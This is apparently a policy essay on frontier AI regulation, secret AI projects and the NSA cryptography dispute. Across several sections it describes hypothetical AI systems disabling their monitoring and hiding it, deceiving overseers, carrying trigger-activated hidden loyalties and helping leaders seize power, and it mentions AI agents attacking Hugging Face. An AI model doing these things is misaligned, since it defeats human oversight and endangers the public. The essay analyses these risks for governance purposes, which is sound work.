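The American threshold is 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. SSI could easily have paid for this, but it has not disclosed whether any of its training runs has crossed the threshold.

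### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the text reproduced in *SB 53*, a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with which it intends to cross the threshold. The computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, so a company can also cross it by continuing to train an older model.

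Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If SSI has started a large enough training run, this rule could apply to its assurance that safety "always remains ahead".

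The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a spy copied them and nobody was hurt, the company might have nothing to report. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company is the first to judge whether that has happened.

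A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the dangers of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

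Within the office, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. A state official may therefore know about a danger that the company's customers do not. The arrangement could work well for secret projects, because it informs the state without informing competitors. But it applies only to companies above the revenue threshold.

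Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. One version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The final law requires large developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment. Later amendments also made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

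Only large frontier developers face that penalty. A smaller company that ignores its duty to report an incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine. An employee can still take a smaller company to court under the whistleblower protections.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on the computing to train its frontier models, according to Willkie (2025). This definition could have covered a well-funded laboratory without customers. The bill would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

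The state then rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and drops the ban on releasing dangerous models.

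Some of New York's rules are stricter. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and share the office's running costs. If the company is private, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Fines, which also apply only to large developers, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

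The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SSI's two known locations are in California and Israel, so the act may not apply to it. But the new office can consider additional reporting requirements, and it could try to use that power to learn more about smaller developers.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's law has no revenue threshold, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

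These duties fall on a "provider", a company that puts a model on the EU market. The act excludes research and development before that point. Its introductory notes suggest that purely internal use does not count as putting a model on the market, as long as it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory outside Europe that releases nothing there is therefore mostly outside the act's scope, however powerful its model.

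Notification is a partial exception. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies usually plan their computing in advance, so one that intends to release a model in Europe may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The rule is harder to apply to a company that has not decided whether to release its model.

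The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and to submit a report on each model by the time they release it. Their security has to guard against insiders as well as outside thieves. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. This evaluation requirement is much closer to an external audit than anything in the two American laws.

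### A hypothetical laboratory with 50 people and no revenue

A hypothetical laboratory in California has 50 employees, several billion dollars from investors and no revenue. In early 2027 it finishes a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. Its researchers start using the model to write software and plan experiments, but nobody outside the company has access to it.

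The laboratory has counted as a frontier developer under California law since the training run began, but it does not have to publish anything, write a risk framework or send the state assessments of internal use. It must tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It does not have to tell the state that it exists, so officials might first hear of the model when something goes wrong.

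New York's act does not apply if all the work happens in California. If a few researchers help develop the model from an office in Manhattan, the laboratory must also report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours and obey a similar ban on misleading statements. New York still does not require a framework, assessments or an ownership statement. The EU requires nothing unless the laboratory plans to put the model on the European market, in which case it should already have notified the Commission.

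Suppose the model learns to switch off its monitoring program and to hide this from the researchers. If the researchers decide this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, they must report it to California within 15 days. If they decide it was a harmless quirk, they don't have to report it, and no inspector will visit to check.

In America, the laboratory would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the model. The report must give the laboratory's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The laboratory does not have to include an assessment of the model's dangers. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as release, so the laboratory could invite safety evaluators without having to publish the report.

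A release in Europe would change much more. The laboratory would need a representative in the EU, technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, as well as the testing, security and incident reporting required for models with systemic risk. The Commission could demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so even a laboratory with no revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

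If the model then earned $600 million in 2028, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer in both states in January 2029. In California, it would have to publish a framework, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, send the state regular summaries about internal use and set up an anonymous channel for safety staff. It could also be fined for the first time, though the $1 million maximum would be less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. In New York, if the act applied, it would have similar duties and would also have to disclose its main owners. Its duties in the EU would stay the same.

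The laboratory could also qualify as large without selling anything. Under both American laws, its revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. If a large technology company bought the laboratory, the buyer's revenue would count, and the main duties would apply even if the laboratory still had the same 50 people and unreleased model. An ordinary minority investment would not have this effect. Nvidia's revenue would count toward SSI's only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and a $5 billion stake in a company worth about $32 billion would not normally give it control.

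### Should revenue decide who has to report?

There are good reasons to spare small companies. If writing frameworks and regular assessments took three full-time employees, they would be 6 percent of the staff at a 50-person laboratory but a negligible share at a company with thousands of employees. Heavy paperwork could discourage new competitors, including some that want to be more careful than the leading companies. Companies with less revenue also tend to have fewer customers, so a fault in one of their models may affect fewer people. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

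That reasoning fits a struggling startup much better than SSI. A company that can afford a training run above 10^26 operations can also afford a few people to document its risks, and it may not be behind the frontier. The computing threshold already exempts nearly every small company, so the revenue threshold mainly adds an exemption for companies with a lot of investment and little revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger during internal deployment. The damage a model could do inside a laboratory depends on its abilities, the systems it can reach and how closely people watch it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. If the same model had belonged to a company without revenue, California would not have expected regular assessments of its internal use.

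New York's original test, based on spending on computing, would have suited this problem better. A test based on money raised would also cover companies like SSI, though a company might avoid it by renting computers from an investor at a discount. Any test that relies on computing could also miss a dangerous model that needs less of it. SSI is betting on a new research direction, and if it finds a way to build such a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the two American laws' duties for frontier developers would not apply.

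California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, partly to ensure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". That description would fit SSI if it has crossed the computing threshold. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the revenue threshold.

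## Arguments for and against building frontier AI in secret

Under current American law, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue can keep nearly everything about a powerful model secret. Some people think the most advanced AI should be built this way, or even inside a secret government project, because a thief or a hostile state could do more harm with it than a careless developer could. Others think that building it in secret would be more dangerous than risking its theft.

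A developer can hide a model's weights, its training methods, its abilities, evidence that it misbehaves, or its existence. A good reason for hiding one of these may be a poor reason for hiding another, but both sides of the debate often treat secrecy as a single choice.

### Theft, dangerous findings and rivals

The weights of a large model fit into files of a few terabytes, and anyone with unrestricted access can copy them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The article describes a five-level security scale devised by researchers at the research organization RAND. The lowest level stops amateur hackers, and the highest, SL5, has to withstand a state spy agency that assigns a thousand or more people to the theft. The agency could hack the computers, recruit employees, tamper with chips before delivery, and work out details of a model's design from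 the building's power use.

SL5 would require guarded buildings with no connection to outside networks, and constant monitoring of the staff. A project could lose many of its best people as a result. By one estimate nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass a background check. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warned that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replied that most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the weights, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules. If Nevo is right, the danger of theft justifies tightly restricting access to the weights but not hiding the whole project.

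Keeping a model inside the company makes it harder to copy. Outsiders can train a smaller model to imitate a released one by collecting its answers, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo said that nobody yet has a reliable way to stop attackers from stealing the weights of a model connected to the internet.

A dangerous finding is harder to protect than a model's weights. If a model discovers how to make a disease more deadly or how to break a common cipher, the essential idea may fit on a page, and nobody can take it back once it spreads.

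Advocates of secrecy also worry that announcing an advance shows rivals it is possible, and sometimes hints at how to achieve it, which may make them hurry and cut corners on safety. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of expert researchers, by 2027. They would then use it for AI research and might make a decade's progress in a year. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

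Aschenbrenner thought the companies' security was far too weak to keep China from stealing their weights and methods, and that only a government could protect them adequately. He expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

He also thought the project would be safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to check that its AI was under control, but would lose that chance if a rival stole the weights. He preferred a government chain of command, subject to courts and elections, to control by a company's chief executive.

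In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Two years later, no such project is publicly known, and private companies still build the leading American models. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and the government has become more involved.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not find out why the government keeps it quiet. The president has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Task Force.

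This is far from what Aschenbrenner wanted, because the companies still own the models and handle their own security. But it means intelligence officials now take part in safety decisions that the public cannot see.

### Few reviewers and no outside warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would probably end in disaster. He guessed that companies typically told the public about a new frontier ability three to nine months after first achieving it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might stop them. He also expects secrecy to become easier to keep, because AI will do much of the research and fewer people will need to know.

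As a result, perhaps a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest systems were aligned, meaning that they had the goals their developers intended. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read the reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, researchers might propose redesigning a model so that people could follow its thoughts, at great expense and with no guarantee of success, while the existing model seemed to be behaving well. The people deciding would have strong reasons to believe the existing model was fine. They could ask outside experts, but they would not ask many because each one would add to the risk of a leak.

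Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that an AI lets its developers notice and fix from failures that it tries to hide. Once AI systems are more capable than people and have wide access to a company's computers, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few of these, and concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI whose overseers believe it is aligned.

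More reviewers can improve the chance of finding a problem, because they don't all run the same tests and only one of them has to find it. The gain may be small if an AI that fools thirty experts can also fool three thousand. But METR and Redwood Research needed only two people and three weeks to find new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which later became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, examined the risks of companies using AI models internally. A model used only by its developer doesn't face the complaints from customers, tests by outside researchers and questions from regulators that follow a public release. It may also have access to the code and data used to build its successors, so a model with hidden aims could pass those aims on. If AI research also sped up, people might no longer understand each new system before the next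 one arrived. Apollo wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules on who could use a model and for what, and share selected information with the government.

The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument's claim about missing warnings, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally. There is no public evidence that the agents tried to influence the training of later models, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

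### A few people with an obedient AI

An aligned AI could still be dangerous, depending on whose orders it follows. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do these jobs, a leader could seize power without their cooperation.

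Forethought's researchers worry about AI that openly obeys one leader regardless of the law. They also worry about hidden loyalties, where a model seems to serve all its users but secretly serves the person who arranged its training. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI much better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything available to the rest of the government.

Secrecy makes the last two dangers worse. A hidden loyalty only has to go unnoticed by the people allowed to examine the model, and a secret project that is well ahead of everyone else has exclusive access by definition.

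Kokotajlo argues that the White House would probably be part of such a project. If the company didn't tell the president, a whistleblower could alarm him and get the project shut down, whereas a president who had already approved it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo doesn't assume that anyone involved starts out with bad intentions. The leaders might make reckless decisions along the way, come to fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

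Aschenbrenner would reply that a government has legal checks that a company lacks. The history of the NSA's warrantless surveillance suggests that those checks depend heavily on people. President Bush changed the program after senior officials prepared to resign, and he could not easily have governed without them. An AI doing their work would not threaten to resign unless someone had trained it to refuse illegal orders.

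This is speculative. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, and being able to write excellent software doesn't enable an AI to arrest people. But governments will probably hand soldiers' and officials' jobs to AI gradually, so people may not notice when human refusals to obey orders can no longer stop a coup.

### Races that weren't happening

Many arguments for speed and secrecy assume that a rival is close behind, and some very capable people have been wrong about this. Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt at one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons under threat of deportation.

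Ellsberg had made a similar mistake. In the late 1950s he worked at RAND on ways to deter a Soviet surprise attack. Secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, perhaps by 1960. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The government classified the new figure above top secret. Ellsberg came to believe that his access to secrets had misled him, because he and his colleagues had trusted alarming estimates that few others could examine.

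Better information alone would not have been enough. Other scientists at Los Alamos could have learned what Rotblat knew, and they stayed. Officials can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years.

The race in AI is easier to see than either of these, because companies release models and anyone can compare them. But a developer can't see how good its rivals' unreleased models are, so it may rush to catch up with a system that doesn't exist. This mistake becomes more likely as developers become more secretive.

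Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, just as Stalin learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If so, secrecy mainly keeps the American public from finding out. His argument is weaker for competition between American companies, which probably can't spy on each other as well as a foreign intelligence service can, so a detailed announcement might tell them something they would not otherwise learn.

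### The cryptography dispute

In December 2026 the public learned of a disagreement over AI research that was dangerous to publish. The research concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking, private messages and much else.

The companies had been fairly open about this work at first. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, so AI could help show which of the new methods deserved trust.

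VandeHei says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were privately advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), they were to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Chen warned that a breakthrough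 could "melt the internet".

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Reuters' sources, cited in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google had practically stopped in November, and all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing the story.

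Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and they did not mention a pause. Both had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

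The companies were therefore hiding the attacks but publishing the remedy, which was to switch quickly to the post-quantum standards. They planned to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Publishing only the remedy resembles the colonel's plan to give the staff at Oak Ridge rules without reasons, but it suits encryption better, because the new standards are public and an engineer can install them without understanding what is wrong with the old ones. However, organizations that can't replace all their old encryption at once would like to know what to replace first.

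The silence also let rumors spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the attacks broke or only weakened them. People online claimed that major ciphers had been broken and that banks might be exposed within days. The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, one of the most widely used ciphers, was not compromised, but its sources were anonymous.

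Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give people time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because independent experts have attacked it for years and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The joint statement cited her on this point. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have long made the same argument.

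Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that businesses and the government will be more exposed if fewer researchers look for weaknesses.

Whether Goldwasser is right about a pause depends on how an enemy would get the attacks. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. If American laboratories are far ahead and poorly guarded, any attack they discover could be stolen, and a pause gives everyone time to replace old encryption. If foreign laboratories are close behind, a pause leaves the weaknesses in place and only prevents defenders from finding them. Outsiders can't tell how close foreign laboratories are, partly because the companies won't say when they made their discoveries. But two companies made discoveries independently within months of each other, which suggests that others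 could too.

The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted would also have trouble checking its results, because it would have fewer experts. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can verify some attacks by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Results that merely speed up an attack are much harder to verify. A computer can check a proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

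VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes. Reuters described a proposal that would let the agency see any significant finding first, which could tempt it to exploit a weakness before getting it fixed.

Other proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit ordinary customers' use of AI to look for flaws. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), the restrictions would also keep academic researchers from using AI tools for this work, and the NSA's legal authority to impose them is unclear.

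VandeHei calls the cooperation between the companies and the government "smart, proactive thinking". This seems right about the attacks themselves, because there were good reasons to withhold the methods while people replaced the vulnerable systems. The case for keeping the NSA's request secret is much weaker, because reading the NSA's proposed rules would not help anyone break a cipher. Publishing the request would have told attackers that the companies had found something, but the government revealed that in its own warning on December 2.

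### Keeping the weights secret and publishing the risks

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to be able to study them, but he does not want companies to publish weights, which terrorists could use. His proposals and several others would each disclose something different.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|
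| Publish the abilities of internal models | Best scores on chosen tests | Everyone | Rivals learn what is possible and how far behind they are |
| Publish safety cases | Why the developer thinks a model is safe | Everyone | Details of monitoring could help someone evade it |
| Publish incidents | What a model did and which safeguards failed | Everyone, perhaps after a delay | Attackers might learn of an unrepaired weakness |
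| Let outside researchers test internal models | How the models behave | At least 10,000 people, in Kokotajlo's version | Users could misuse a model or train an imitation from its answers |
| Clear outside experts | Whatever they need, including methods | A few named people | Each expert could leak or become a target for spies |
| Brief legislators | The project's existence, abilities and main risks | Selected members and staff | A few more people could leak, though they need no technical secrets |
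| Set rules against hidden loyalties | The rules, and the training records needed to check them | The rules to everyone, the records to auditors | Auditors would see valuable training methods |

Publishing reports of incidents offers the most benefit for the least risk. OpenAI and METR both described the attack on Hugging Face in detail without giving anyone the model. A company could delay publication until it had fixed a weakness, if someone else limited how long it could wait.

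Scores are also fairly safe to publish, because they don't explain how to train a model. Under Kokotajlo's plan, a company would have to start publishing its best internal results once its models reached a certain level on agreed tests. A competitor could still learn from an unexpected jump in scores. If that were a serious concern, companies could publish ranges instead of exact figures.

Publishing a safety case takes more care. Kokotajlo wants companies to keep their safety cases up to date, invite public comments on them and let employees criticize them publicly without asking permission. He estimates that this and wider testing would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear more objections first. Uncensored posts by employees are the riskiest part, because even a careful person can reveal a method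 without realizing it. A company could publish the argument and show the sensitive evidence only to approved reviewers, but then the public would have to trust those reviewers.

Letting 10,000 researchers use internal models would weaken security the most. Kokotajlo wants the company to monitor them heavily, but it would be hard to stop all of them from collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it. Giving so many people a model that could find new attacks on encryption would also be reckless, unless the company could reliably block that use. It would be safer to have fewer researchers and have them work on the company's premises, as embedded evaluators do.

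Giving outside experts security clearances suits material that nobody should publish, such as the attacks found by OpenAI and Anthropic. A government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, so the experts would need clearances before an emergency. Someone other than the project's leader would also have to choose them. The NSA's reported plan would instead use clearances to decide who may do the research at all. That could leave fewer independent experts even as more people held clearances.

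Briefing legislators poses little risk to secrecy, because they can ask whether a project should continue without seeing the model's weights or the methods. They would need technical staff with security clearances, and to hear from the project's internal critics as well as its managers, to avoid the one-sided briefings that Congress got on the NSA's warrantless surveillance.

Forethought's researchers want clear rules that AI must not help anyone seize power illegally, and checks that nobody has given a model a secret loyalty. A company can publish such a rule without weakening its security, but enforcing it is difficult. A model might act on a secret loyalty only when the person it serves gives a particular signal, so an ordinary test would probably miss it. Auditors would therefore need records of the training data and of everyone who changed it, and those records are among a company's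 most valuable secrets.

A two-person rule for changes to a model's training would help against a single dishonest engineer, but less against a chief executive who could give orders to both people.
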